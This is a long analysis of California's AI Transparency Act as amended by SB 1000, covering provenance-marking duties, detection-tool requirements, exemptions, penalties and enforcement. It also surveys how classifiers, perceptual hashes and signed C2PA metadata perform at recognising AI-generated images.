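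CITED wanted to keep the option of visible labels. It argued that they are the most accessible way for people to see quickly where content came from, and that in "the vast majority of use cases" their usefulness outweighs the risk of misleading people. It pointed to Washington State's HB 1170, which copied California's original approach, including visible labels.

CITED was right that a label is more convenient than a tool, because it reaches everyone who sees the picture, not only those who already have doubts and take the trouble to check. But users chose whether to add the label, and someone planning to deceive others would not have added one. Removing the option therefore does little to weaken the public's protection against deliberate fakes. The loss is greater for honest users, who can no longer count on every provider to offer a label, and for viewers who come across their pictures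 out of context.

AB 853 should eventually make up for part of this loss. From 1 January 2027, three months after the label option ended, large platforms must tell users about standards-based data, so an invisible mark can produce a visible notice beside a post. This will not help with pictures that people receive by email or in small private chats.

### Where "technically feasible" now applies

Under the 2024 law, a mark had to convey the required details and be hard to remove only as far as was feasible. The law set no feasibility limit on the requirements to include a mark, make it detectable by the provider's tool and follow industry standards.

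SB 1000 moves the phrase about feasibility to the start of the section, where it limits the duty to embed a disclosure as well as every criterion that follows. The 2024 duty to embed one was absolute, so Morrison Foerster understated the change when it told clients that providers must "still" embed disclosures to the extent feasible.

The phrase "to the extent" suggests that a provider must still meet the criteria it can, even if it cannot meet them all. For example, a company that can attach signed metadata to a video but cannot make a mark that survives heavy compression would still have to attach the metadata. The Legislature also deleted the words "and reasonable", which had further limited the duty to convey details, so a provider can no longer omit a detail, such as the time of creation, merely because recording it would be unreasonable.

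SB 1000 did not put "technically feasible" or any similar phrase in section 22757.2, which contains the tool duty. On 9 June the Legislature amended both that section and the one on marking content, where it moved "technically feasible" to the front. A provider therefore has an excuse when it cannot make a lasting mark, but the Act does not expressly excuse it when its tool cannot recognise the file afterwards.

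### A picture that has lost its mark

Suppose someone uses a company's generator to make a picture of a collapsed bridge. The company attaches signed metadata and adds a good watermark. Someone else takes a screenshot, crops it and sends it through an app that compresses it heavily. These steps remove both the metadata and the watermark. A driver who receives the picture uploads it to the company's tool, which reports that it found no disclosure.

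The company has probably met its duty to embed a disclosure, assuming no feasible mark would have survived. It is much less clear whether its tool complies. The committee analyses of SB 1000 do not discuss such a case, so the arguments on both sides are readings of the text, not settled law.

The company can first point out that legislators changed the tool's name from a term about detecting AI to one about verifying disclosures, and a tool can't verify a disclosure that is no longer there. The company can also argue, as it could under the 2024 law, that accurately reporting that the picture has no mark still lets the driver "assess" it.

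The rules for third-party tools also support the company. A third-party tool must be compatible with the provider's latent disclosures, but the Act does not require the provider to share its stored records or a classifier trained on its output. Without them, the tool could do little with a picture that has lost its marks. If tools had to recognise such pictures, so few third-party tools would qualify that the Legislature would have created an option hardly anyone could use.

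The driver's side can answer that the main criterion concerns origin, namely whether the system "created or altered" the content, and the company's system did create this picture. Legislators amended that sentence to exclude minor modifications. They could also have made the criterion whether the content contains a disclosure, but they left the rest of the sentence unchanged. Morrison Foerster also told clients that the duty to let users assess a file's origin had not changed.

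The driver's side can also still argue, as under the 2024 law, that if a tool only had to read disclosures, the duty to let users assess origin would add little to the duty to output provenance data. The first duty would still add something, since a tool might read a private watermark that does not count as provenance data, or explain what a technical record means. But the more natural conclusion is that the Legislature meant the two duties to serve different purposes.

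The missing feasibility limit supports the same conclusion. The driver's side could argue that, without that limit, the company must use another method when its marks fail, such as comparing the upload with stored records or running a classifier.

The third-party conditions can also support the driver's side. An outside tool must both comply with section 22757.2 and be compatible with the provider's disclosures. If complying with the section meant only reading those disclosures, the compatibility condition would be unnecessary. The company can reasonably reply that the condition makes clear whose disclosures the outside tool must read.

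On balance, the argument that a disclosure-reading tool complies is stronger than it was under the 2024 law. The new name and the third-party option fit a system of standard marks and shared readers better than a duty to recognise every picture a company has ever made, however damaged the copy. But a company making this argument must ask a court to give the tool's name and the Act's general design more weight than the plain words of the main criterion.

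The Legislature could settle whether a tool that only reads marks is enough with a short amendment. It could require the tool to check only whether a file contains the provider's disclosure, in which case a tool that only reads marks would comply. Or it could keep the requirement that the tool address a file's origin and add "to the extent it is technically feasible", which would require providers to use other methods where they work.

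## Who must offer a tool now, and what happens if they do not?

SB 1000 removed the threshold of a million monthly users, so a student who trains an image generator and puts it on a website with forty visitors a month is now a covered provider. Small providers face the same penalty for not offering a tool as large ones such as Google.

The system must still be publicly accessible, so the Act doesn't cover a generator that only a film studio's own staff can use. The provider's location makes no difference, so a company in Berlin must offer a tool if Californians can use its website.

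### Why the Legislature removed the threshold

In his statement on the bill, which CalMatters reproduces, Senator Becker justified the change by saying that current provenance standards cost little to implement "relative to costs of model development". *SB 1000* (2026), a May analysis by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, gives a second reason, to reach "those who download and modify open-source systems".

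Some developers publish models that anyone can download, run and alter. If the original software marks every picture it makes, a person who downloads it may be able to remove the marking step. Under the 2024 law, someone who then offered the altered system to the public did not have to mark its output or supply a tool for checking it until the system had more than a million monthly users.

The two reasons are hard to reconcile. Becker's comparison works for a company that trains its own model, because training costs so much that signed metadata adds little to the total. But people who download a finished model avoid that expense, so it is fairer to compare their cost of adding metadata with the cost of running a small website. SB 1000 helps them by letting them link to another company's tool, though they must still mark what their system produces.

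The second reason is stronger, but limited. A person who strips the marking step from an open model and makes fake pictures at home has no duty under the Act, because they have not offered a system to the public. The change does apply to public websites and apps. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) describes how open models have helped to spread sites that turn photographs of clothed people into realistic nudes. Their operators may well ignore a labelling law, but prosecutors can now bring claims against small operators too.

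Small developers seem to have played little part in the debate. No organisation registered opposition to the bill, and the Assembly passed the final version by 72 votes to 0 on 25 August.

### Three providers

A large chatbot company whose system generates text, images and speech was a covered provider before SB 1000 and still is. It must mark the images and speech and offer a tool that covers both, but it has no such duty for the text.

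Suppose two people run a tattoo design app. They downloaded an open image model, trained it further on tattoo drawings and put it online, where 3,000 people a month use it. The 2024 law did not apply to them, but they are now almost certainly a covered provider because they altered the model and the Legislature wanted to reach people who do that.

Their position would be less clear if they had put the downloaded model online unchanged. They could argue that they had coded a website and that someone else had produced the AI. But the Act defines AI as an "engineered or machine-based system" that generates outputs from the input it receives, which could describe the whole app, including the part they wrote. The Senate analysis mentions people who download *and modify* systems, which helps the pair a little, but the Act does not require modification. A cautious developer would assume the duty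 applies.

The third provider offers a chatbot that produces only text. It still counts as a covered provider, because the Act's definition of a generative AI system includes text, but it has no images, video or audio to mark. Read literally, the Act still requires the company to give the public a tool for assessing whether its chatbot made a given picture. Since the chatbot cannot make pictures, a page that always answered "no" would be accurate.

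A court would probably not penalise a company for failing to publish such a page. But SB 1000 added no exemption for text-only systems, and by removing the threshold it extended this oddity to every small public chatbot. The company's position would change if it added a button that read answers aloud in a synthetic voice, because its system would then produce audio.

### Video games and speech aids

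The 2024 law exempted services that provided "exclusively non-user-generated video game, television, streaming, movie, or interactive experiences". The final text of SB 1000 keeps the exemption only for video games, a limit added by the August amendments. Becker had first proposed an even narrower exemption, for games that could not produce highly realistic images, but by June, after talks with the industry, he had restored the 2024 wording.

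Film and television companies probably lose less than this suggests, because a studio that makes a series with its own private generator has not opened that generator to the public. The change matters more for services like an interactive story site where visitors prompt an AI to draw the next scene. Such a site might once have claimed to be an "interactive experience". The word "exclusively" also limits the exemption for games, so a game that lets players generate their own characters with AI probably falls outside it.

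The other exemption took longer to settle. Becker's original bill exempted products intended mainly to help disabled people, if their makers designed them to prevent anyone from downloading or storing the output. The March amendments deleted that provision. On 9 June, Disability Rights California, an advocacy group, wrote to the Assembly committee about people with conditions such as ALS or cerebral palsy who use AI voice tools in place of natural speech. The group argued that marking the tools' output "risks mischaracterizing human-authored speech as synthetic content" and could reveal that the speaker has a disability. It suggested exempting such audio tools.

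Becker feared that bad actors would use an outright exemption to avoid marking their content. He instead amended the bill so that the latent disclosure would indicate whether a system was "designed to primarily function as assistive technology". This partly answers the group's first objection, since a listener who checks a recording would learn that the words spoken by the synthetic voice may be a person's own. But it makes the second problem worse, because identifying the system as assistive technology comes close to revealing a disability that an ordinary AI mark would only hint at.

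The final version of the Act exempts systems designed to function primarily as assistive technology until 1 January 2029. From that date, these systems must mark their output, and every provider's mark must state whether its system is designed primarily as assistive technology. The exemption depends on the system's design, not on who uses it, so someone with ALS who speaks through an ordinary voice-cloning service does not benefit from it even now.

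SB 1000 sets a penalty of $50,000 per violation for a provider that falsely represents its system as primarily assistive. Each day counts as a separate violation, so a false claim that lasts thirty days could cost the provider $1.5 million.

The penalty for false claims expires on 1 January 2029, the day the new statement in the mark becomes compulsory. The ban on false claims continues after that, but the Act expressly excludes it from the ordinary $5,000 penalty. A prosecutor could perhaps get around this by arguing that a false statement in the mark breaches the separate duty to convey whether the system is assistive. The drafters may have assumed that nobody would lie once there was no exemption to gain.

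### When a customer removes the marks

AI companies often license their systems to other businesses, which build products on them. The 2024 law required a provider to oblige its licensees by contract to keep the marking capability. If the provider learned that a licensee had removed it, the provider had 96 hours to revoke the licence. SB 1000 replaced this with a procedure that gives the licensee a chance to repair the fault:

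1. When it grants the licence, the provider tells the licensee about the licensee's obligations under the Act.
2. If the provider knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours from the discovery to end the licensee's authorisation or send a notice of noncompliance.
3. A licensee that receives a notice must bring the system into compliance or stop using it and making it available. It has 96 hours to report to the provider which of these it did.
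4. If no report arrives, or the report shows that the licensee did neither, the provider must report the licensee to the Attorney General.

An altered system can therefore stay online for seven days (72 hours plus 96 hours) after the provider finds out. The Act sets no deadline for the final report to the Attorney General. SB 1000 also requires the Attorney General to create a channel for receiving such reports, again with no deadline.

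The provider has to act only on what it knows, and the Act expressly does not require it to monitor its licensees. This is fair to a company with thousands of customers, but it also gives such a company a reason not to check on them. The word "identifiable" matters most for open models, because a developer can put a notice in the licence but usually can't warn someone who downloaded the model anonymously. Removing the user threshold partly fixes this, because anyone who alters the model and offers it to the public now has duties of their own.

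TechNet wanted a clear exemption for systems that providers supply to businesses. It told the Assembly committee that providers would otherwise face liability for what their customers generate, despite having "no knowledge of, control over, or intent regarding the specific content". The final text contains no such exemption.

TechNet's argument is weaker than it sounds, because the Act does not make a provider liable for what a picture shows. It penalises missing marks and missing tools, and a provider controls whether content is marked when it leaves the provider's system. TechNet had a better case when it complained that the June draft left developers to police their customers. The August amendments partly addressed that complaint by putting duties directly on licensees and allowing a provider to warn a customer instead of cutting it off. A company that sells only to businesses might argue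 that its system is not "publicly accessible", but the Act does not define the phrase.

### What a missing tool costs

A violator owes a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day a covered provider is in breach counts as a separate violation. A provider that offers no tool for 30 days therefore faces a $150,000 penalty, plus the reasonable legal fees of whoever wins the case against it.

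The total could be higher if the provider also fails to mark its output. A prosecutor might count two violations a day, one for each duty, for a total of $300,000. If every unmarked picture counted separately, 1,000 pictures would cost the provider $5 million. That reading is less likely, because the daily rule would serve little purpose if each file already counted as a violation. The daily rule applies only to covered providers, large online platforms and makers of capture devices. A licensee that isn't itself a covered provider owes $5,000 per violation, but the Act does not expressly multiply that by the day.

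The Act sets the same penalty regardless of a company's size. At $150,000 a month, it may cost a large AI company less than the engineers who maintain the tool, but it could force the two people with the tattoo app to close their business. The Act gives licensees 96 hours after a warning to correct a fault, but gives providers no such period.

The Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue. According to Morgan Lewis, private individuals cannot, so a photographer whose real picture a tool wrongly attributes to AI has to persuade one of those officials to sue. This was usual for California's AI and privacy bills in 2026. WilmerHale's review of them, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), found a new private right to sue only in a law on chatbots that talk with children.

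The state does not seem to have planned for many cases. In *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), the California Senate Committee on Appropriations warned that widening the definition of a covered provider might bring more lawsuits, with staff costs of about $10,500 for each eight-hour day in court. But the state's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, expected no significant effect on its budget.

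### The change of rules on 30 September

SB 1000 took effect when it was signed, so small developers had no time to prepare for their new duty. Large providers had almost two years between the signing of SB 942 and its start. By 5 December, a small provider that had offered no tool since 30 September had been in breach for 67 days, which comes to $335,000 in penalties at $5,000 a day.

For companies that had broken the old rules, the Legislature included a clause that ends suits filed before 30 September over conduct the amended Act allows. This would end a suit over failing to offer users a visible label, for example, but a suit over a missing tool could presumably continue, since the provider must still offer one. The 2024 duty applied for 59 full days before the change, so a large company with no tool during that time could owe $295,000.

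The clause covers only suits filed before SB 1000 took effect, so it does not address a city attorney who sues in November over a label missing in August. Read literally, it would leave that suit in a stronger position than one filed earlier, which the Legislature is very unlikely to have wanted.

### Enforcement and challenges so far

The question may never arise, because by early December 2026 no lawsuit to enforce the Act had come to light, nor had any official guidance on the tool duty or court challenge to the Act. Attorney General Rob Bonta has acted against AI companies on other grounds. His office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that he was monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws in general. In November he sued OpenAI, but over cybersecurity incidents and the testing of advanced models (California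 Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

A case about another Californian law could affect the AI Transparency Act. Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data, arguing that it violates the company's right to free speech. A district court refused to block the law, and California has asked the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The dispute is partly about how strong a reason a state needs to make a company disclose facts. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that the district court applied an intermediate standard, while California wants a more lenient one that would also protect other disclosure laws. The AI Transparency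 Act also compels disclosure, since each mark must name the provider and its system, so a strict ruling would give providers grounds to challenge it.

Congress could also preempt, or override, the Act. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order seeking a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI in place of differing state laws, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026). In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

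A list of questions and answers from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) names SB 942, the California Act, among the laws this draft would preempt in part. The federal standards agency NIST would write voluntary standards "in lieu of government-mandated content provenance requirements". That wording suggests the draft would preempt the duty to embed marks. Even if the duty to offer a tool survived, the tool would have far fewer marks to read if providers could choose whether to mark their output.

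In July, House members introduced a separate bill drawn from the draft, but it concerned audits and transparency reports for developers of the most advanced models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). No new federal effort aimed specifically at the California Act has been reported since August.

SB 1000 may nevertheless have made the Act a more attractive target. Trahan's office objected to AB 2013 because it had no size threshold, so startups and open-source developers had to comply alongside the largest companies. The office described SB 942 as applying to companies with more than a million monthly users, but California removed that threshold with SB 1000 less than four months later.

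## Can a provider recognise its own output without an embedded mark?

A company whose generator runs on its own servers can often recognise a picture that has lost its marks. It can train a classifier to estimate whether its system made the picture, or keep a record of everything the system produces and check the picture against it. Both methods make mistakes, and they are least reliable when the system only edited a real photograph or when people run the model on their own computers.

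### How a classifier reaches a verdict

To build a classifier, a developer collects pictures that the system made and pictures that it didn't, such as photographs and the output of other companies' generators. The developer then trains a neural network to give each picture a score between 0 and 1, repeatedly adjusting the network so that the scores move towards 1 for the system's own pictures and towards 0 for the rest. After enough rounds, the network responds to traces that the generator leaves behind, often in textures too fine for a person to notice.

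The developer must then choose a threshold score above which the tool attributes a picture to the system. Suppose the developer tests the classifier on 1,000 of the system's pictures and 1,000 photographs. With a threshold of 0.5, it recognises 950 of the system's pictures but wrongly flags 50 photographs. With a threshold of 0.9, it wrongly flags only 5 photographs but recognises just 800 of the system's pictures. These numbers are invented, but as long as some photographs score higher than some of the system's pictures, the developer can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

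A provider has an advantage over an outside developer in training a classifier to recognise its output, because it can make as many training pictures as it likes with its own system, even before release. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (Singhi, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) notes that detectors trained on one generator do poorly on others, but this matters less to a provider that only has to recognise its own pictures. The provider must still retrain the classifier for each new version of its generator and continue to recognise pictures from old versions, which people keep sharing.

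### OpenAI's classifier for DALL·E 3

In October 2023, OpenAI announced a classifier to recognise images made by DALL·E 3, its image generator at the time. OpenAI (2024) explained why it chose a classifier in a case study for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. The company had considered metadata and watermarks but thought both were too easy to evade, whereas a classifier could still work on a screenshot. In early internal tests, the classifier was over 99% accurate on unmodified images and over 95% accurate after common changes such as cropping, resizing and compression.

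OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (May 2024) gave more useful figures because it reported each kind of error separately.

| Images tested | Share attributed to DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|
| Made by DALL·E 3 | About 98% |
| Not made by AI | Under about 0.5% |
| Made by other AI models | About 5–10% |

The last row matters a good deal for California's duty, which concerns the provider's own system. OpenAI's classifier misidentified images from rival generators as OpenAI's own at least ten times as often as it did images made without AI, presumably because different generators leave similar traces. The figures come from OpenAI's internal tests of an early version, and it did not publish the number of images.

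OpenAI gave access only to testers who applied, beginning with research labs and journalism nonprofits. It had reason to be cautious, having released a classifier for AI-written text in January 2023 and withdrawn it that July because its accuracy was low and people might base important decisions on it despite the warnings.

OpenAI's classifier caught about 98% of the company's own images in tests, but its public checking page relies on marks instead. OpenAI says the page builds on what it learned from the classifier, though it does not list a classifier among the page's checks. Since 31 July 2026 the page has also accepted some audio, and developers can run the same checks through an API.

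### Detectors on files that people really share

Most laboratory tests use clean files, but a picture that a voter wants to check has often passed through several apps and editing programs. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on material that people had flagged as possibly AI-made during 2024. They gathered 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from social media and from users of TrueMedia.org, a free checking site.

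One measure of performance was AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine file. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses has 0.5. Nine open-source detectors scored between 0.87 and 1.00 on the datasets their developers had used, but only between 0.43 and 0.63 on the new material, so several did no better than guessing. The average fall was 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images.

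Commercial detectors did better. The best ones correctly classified 78% of videos, 89% of audio recordings and 82% of images. When the best image detector flagged an image as fake, it was right 99% of the time, but it missed 29% of the fakes. The audio result is probably too high, because the researchers had used commercial detectors to help label some of the harder recordings.

The open-source detectors did poorly partly because they had not been trained on this kind of material. When the researchers retrained them on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest, the best audio detector reached 86% accuracy and the best video detector 75%. The image detectors improved much less, perhaps because the collection had too few images. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) later came close to the commercial detectors' results on the same images with fairly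 simple detectors. This is encouraging for a provider, which can crop and compress its own images before training a classifier on them, so that the training data resembles the files people share.

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and even harder test. It contains 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated publicly, collected by following news reports and fact-checks, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. At a threshold of 0.5, ten specialised image detectors identified 15.5% to 37.7% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 1.7% to 26.5% of the photographs.

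PE-518, the detector with the best record elsewhere, had averaged 95% accuracy on eight other benchmarks, with AI images and photographs weighted equally. On this benchmark it scored 60.6% and detected fewer than a quarter of the AI images. A different threshold would not have solved the problem, because all ten detectors also fell by between 7 and 45 percentage points in AUC, which measures how well a detector ranks AI images above photographs across all thresholds.

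General-purpose AI models did better. Gemini-3.8-Flash found 60% of the AI images and wrongly flagged only 1.6% of the photographs. But these models sometimes relied on facts about the event. Kimi-K3, for example, rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the wildfire. Such facts would help a voter who wants to know whether a picture is real, but they don't show which company's system made it.

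The researchers also paired 20 edited photographs with their originals. On 17 pairs, most of the 24 detectors and models they tested accepted both versions as real. In one pair, someone had removed two parked vehicles from the photograph and submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 classified both versions of that photograph correctly. Failing to detect edits is a serious weakness under the Act, which covers content that a system "created or altered".

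Both studies gave detectors a harder task than the one California sets for providers, because the fakes could come from any generator, including ones new to the detectors. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) speculate that a company's own detectors could be about 95% accurate or better on known generators if nobody has tried to fool them. They add that AI edits inside a real image are harder to detect. OpenAI's figures make 95% look plausible for pictures that a provider's system made from scratch, but none of these tests supports a figure close to that for small edits to photographs.

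### Compression, resizing and sound

*TextRich* (2026) tested detectors on text-heavy images, such as posters, from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. The best detector did very well on the original files but less well after everyday changes such as lowering the resolution, and worst after JPEG compression. The AI images were all PNGs, while some of the genuine ones were JPEGs, which may have made the original files easier to tell apart.

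Other laboratory scores may also be too high for reasons unrelated to the pictures. *Déjà VAE* (2026) found that a widely used benchmark overstated how well detectors work on circulating images. The researchers told the creators of Chameleon, a popular test set, that detectors could use the files' metadata as a shortcut. A detector that learns to rely on such metadata will fail when an app removes it.

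Detectors also shrink images themselves, which can remove the fine traces they need. *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2025) notes that detectors typically work at 224 by 224 pixels, while pictures online can have several million pixels. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, a detector working at 518 by 518 pixels wrongly flagged 1.7% of photographs as AI-generated, against 8.6% for a similar one working at 336 by 336. But the higher-resolution detector found only slightly more of the AI images, 22.8% against 20.5%.

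The evidence on sound is mixed. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that common compression formats such as MP3 moderately reduced detectors' performance, while neural codecs, which use AI to compress and rebuild speech, reduced it sharply. Chandra and colleagues found that even retrained detectors missed many more fakes when there was background music. However, *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (2025) reports that several entries recognised speech from unknown generators with high accuracy, and that ordinary processing reduced their performance only a little.

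A public classifier also has to withstand deliberate attacks. Young and colleagues warn that attackers can learn a detector's weaknesses by studying its results. OpenAI could limit this risk by choosing its testers, but the Act requires a tool that is open to the public and usable by other software. An attacker could therefore automatically submit thousands of slightly different versions of a picture until the tool failed to flag one.

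### Looking a file up

With stored records, the provider saves a code for each picture when the system makes it, and later compares uploads with the saved codes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) had cryptographic hashes in mind. A typical cryptographic hash has 256 binary digits, and changing a single pixel in the picture flips about half of them unpredictably. The tool can therefore find exact copies but not near copies.

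Exact hash matching makes false matches practically impossible, but it is nearly useless here. An unchanged file will match, but it will also still have its signed metadata, so the provider doesn't need the hash. The main exception is a file that has lost its metadata but kept the same pixels, and it will match only if the provider calculated the hash from the pixels alone.

*Perceptual hashes* give similar codes to pictures that look alike. The version that Singhi and colleagues developed, DinoHash, works in three steps:

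1. A neural network describes the picture with 768 numbers, which change little if someone crops or recolours it.
2. A statistical procedure condenses them into 96 numbers that are largely independent of one another.
3. The program writes 1 for each positive number and 0 for each negative one, which produces a code of 96 binary digits.

Suppose a company used this method when its generator made the picture of the collapsed bridge. A driver uploads a cropped and compressed screenshot that has lost its marks. The tool calculates the screenshot's code, compares it with every code in the archive and counts the matching digits. An unrelated picture should match about 48 of the 96 digits by chance, but the screenshot matches the stored bridge picture on 85. If the company has set the threshold at 80, the tool reports a match, and it can add the date and system version saved with the code.

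The threshold again trades one error for another. If each digit of an unrelated picture has an even chance of matching, the probability that at least $\tau$ of the 96 digits match is

$$P(M \ge \tau) = \frac{1}{2^{96}} \sum_{i=\tau}^{96} \binom{96}{i}$$

where $M$ is the number of matching digits. This is tiny for one comparison, but the tool compares each upload with the whole archive.

| Digits that must match | Chance of a false match in one comparison | False matches expected per upload, with a billion stored pictures |
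|---|---|---|
| 72 | About 1 in 2 million | About 500 |
| 80 | About 1 in 100 billion | About 0.01 |
| 88 | About 1 in 500 quadrillion | About 0.000000002 |

At a threshold of 80, about one unrelated photograph in a hundred would match something in the archive. With ten billion stored pictures, about one in ten would. A provider with a growing archive must therefore keep raising the threshold, and each increase makes the tool miss more of the heavily edited copies.

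False matches are probably more common in practice than the formula predicts, because people don't ask for random pictures. Thousands of users may request the same bridge at sunset, and their pictures may have similar codes. Singhi and colleagues relied on the formula because the rate was too small for them to measure. They used a million images to test how well the codes survive editing. They cut 20% off each side, compressed the rest heavily, applied a filter, erased a square and added text. DinoHash withstood these edits better than the rival hash and the watermark they compared it with.

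### When the original photograph matches

Perceptual hashing can also lead a tool to misidentify a genuine photograph as AI output. Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a street to a generator and asks it to remove two parked cars. The company stores a hash of the edited image. The untouched original looks almost the same, so its hash will probably match as well. The tool would then wrongly attribute the original to the company's system.

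Someone could exploit this. A politician's supporter could run an embarrassing but genuine photograph through a generator with a trivial change, then invite journalists to check the original. With a perceptual hash, even copies already in circulation could start to match, whereas a forged watermark would require the supporter to get people to share the marked copy.

Young and colleagues describe a similar trick against classifiers. An attacker makes a synthetic lookalike of a real image, then uses the classifier's correct result for the lookalike to discredit the original. A provider could reduce the danger by also storing codes for photographs users upload and reporting when a picture resembles one of them. But it would then hold records of its customers' photographs.

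### Storage and privacy

At 12 bytes each, a billion codes would fit into 12 gigabytes, less than many phones hold. But Young and colleagues recommend that a person review possible matches, and the reviewer needs something to look at. Storing a small preview of 10 kilobytes for each item would bring the total to about 10 terabytes. Video takes more storage because the provider may need codes for many frames and for the soundtrack. A free public tool could hardly have someone review every match. The Microsoft researchers conclude that this method can't give the public high-confidence answers, and recommend it for manual investigations of high-risk cases.

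Privacy may be a greater obstacle than storage. An archive of codes is a partial record of what people asked the system to make, including pictures they may have since deleted. Singhi and colleagues warn that a leaked code could let someone partly reconstruct the user's request. They also point out that image services often have to delete user data after a fixed period, such as 30 days. If the provider also deletes the code, its tool can no longer recognise the picture.

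They propose a form of encryption that lets computers compare codes without reading them, though they acknowledge that it takes a lot of computing and could be too slow for immediate answers. Several organisations would have to cooperate to decrypt a result, so none of them could look through the archive alone.

At least one large provider has run a search of this kind for its own use. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) mentions internal image and audio search tools that could trace videos back to Sora, its video generator, "with high accuracy", but gives no error rates. The tools built on earlier ones for ChatGPT's images. OpenAI ended Sora in April 2026. The checks listed on its public page do not include such a search.

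### Models on people's own computers

Stored records don't work when someone downloads a model and runs it at home, because the developer never sees the pictures. The developer could program the software to send back a code for each picture, but users could block the code or remove the part of the program that sends it, and many would object.

The developer can still train a classifier on pictures generated with its own copy of the model. But people often train downloaded models further, as the two people with the tattoo app did, and the changed model may leave different traces. The developer can't train a classifier on versions it has never seen.

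### How much of the 2024 duty these methods could meet

The two methods are relevant mainly to the criterion that users can assess a file's origin. Neither could replace a tool that reads marks, because the California Legislature required the tool to output system provenance data "detected in the content". A date from the company's archive, for example, would not count because it was never in the uploaded file.

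Both methods would have been most useful as additions to a mark reader at a large company that runs its generator only on its own servers. The company could have used them to recognise many of the pictures its system made from scratch, even after a screenshot had removed the marks. Cost would have been a weak excuse, since the 2024 law covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. If a court had decided that reading marks was not enough, the company would have struggled to argue that nothing more was possible. It would have had a much better argument about altered photographs, because classifiers miss most small edits and matching against an archive can wrongly flag the original photographs.

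A classifier was the only method a large developer of downloadable models could have added, but the developer could not have relied on it to recognise output from versions of the models that other people had changed.

The tattoo app's owners had no duty under the 2024 law, but an archive would work well for them. If 3,000 people each made ten pictures a month, a year's codes would take up about four megabytes. At a threshold of 80, about four in a million unrelated pictures would match any of those codes. But if the owners link to another company's tool, as SB 1000 allows, that company will not have their archive.

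## How reliably can a tool read an embedded disclosure?

If a file still carries its mark, reading the mark is more reliable than running a classifier. Signed metadata gives an almost certain answer about an unaltered file but rarely survives being uploaded to social media. A watermark survives much more editing, but the tool detects it using a score, so some answers will be wrong.

### Checking signed metadata

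Take the picture of the collapsed bridge again. The company's generator attaches a record in the C2PA format, known as a *manifest*. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a manifest as a set of signed statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. A driver receives an untouched copy of the picture and uploads it to the company's tool, which then has to:

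1. Find the manifest in the file. If there is none, the check ends without a result.
2. Compare the content hash. The generator calculated a cryptographic hash of the picture and put it in the manifest. The tool calculates the hash again from the upload and checks that the two match.
3. Check the signature. The company signed the manifest with a private key that only it holds, and the tool tests the signature with the matching public key. The test fails if anyone has altered the manifest since.
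4. Trace the certificate to a trust list. The public key comes with a certificate stating that the key belongs to the company. The tool checks that the certificate leads back to an issuer on C2PA's list of trusted ones. Without this step, anyone could create a key and put the company's name on it.
5. Read the entries. One names the software that made the picture. Another, the "digital source type", indicates that AI was involved, using a vocabulary from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry.

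A file that passes all five steps is strong evidence that the company's system produced it. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that this assurance is cryptographic, not statistical. The tool needs no threshold, and a genuine photograph cannot pass by accident because nobody has signed a manifest for it with the company's key.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the standard, finds that it guarantees only that software can detect changes to the manifest and to the parts of the file outside an "exclusion range". Someone could therefore alter other metadata inside that range, such as an ordinary date field, and the manifest would still validate. A careful tool would show users only what the signed manifest contains.

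A signature identifies who vouches for a statement but doesn't prove that the statement is true. Young and colleagues consider manifests reliable when a company generates and signs files on its own servers. They have much less confidence in manifests from a personal computer, because its owner can interfere with the program that writes them. Since version 2.3, C2PA's specification has let certificates reflect how secure the signing software or device is, but the industry has not yet agreed on how to show this to the public.

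Some providers don't sign their metadata. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026) reports that Meta AI puts the digital source type in ordinary photo metadata, which anyone can edit. SB 1000 requires provenance data to follow a standard format but does not require a signature, so a tool that finds an unsigned tag would probably have to show it. Before SB 1000 passed, Young and colleagues warned that similar wording in California's rules for platforms and cameras could lead to the spread of manipulated metadata. A tool can reduce this danger by stating clearly which details are signed.

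### Why copies lose the manifest

The manifest is stored alongside the pixels in the file, not in them. When someone takes a screenshot, the phone copies what is on the screen into a new file, which has no manifest. A messaging app that re-encodes a picture to shrink it decodes the picture, compresses it again and usually saves only the pixels. Even if the app copied the manifest across, the content hash would no longer match, because compression changes the pixels. The app would have to sign a new manifest describing what it had done.

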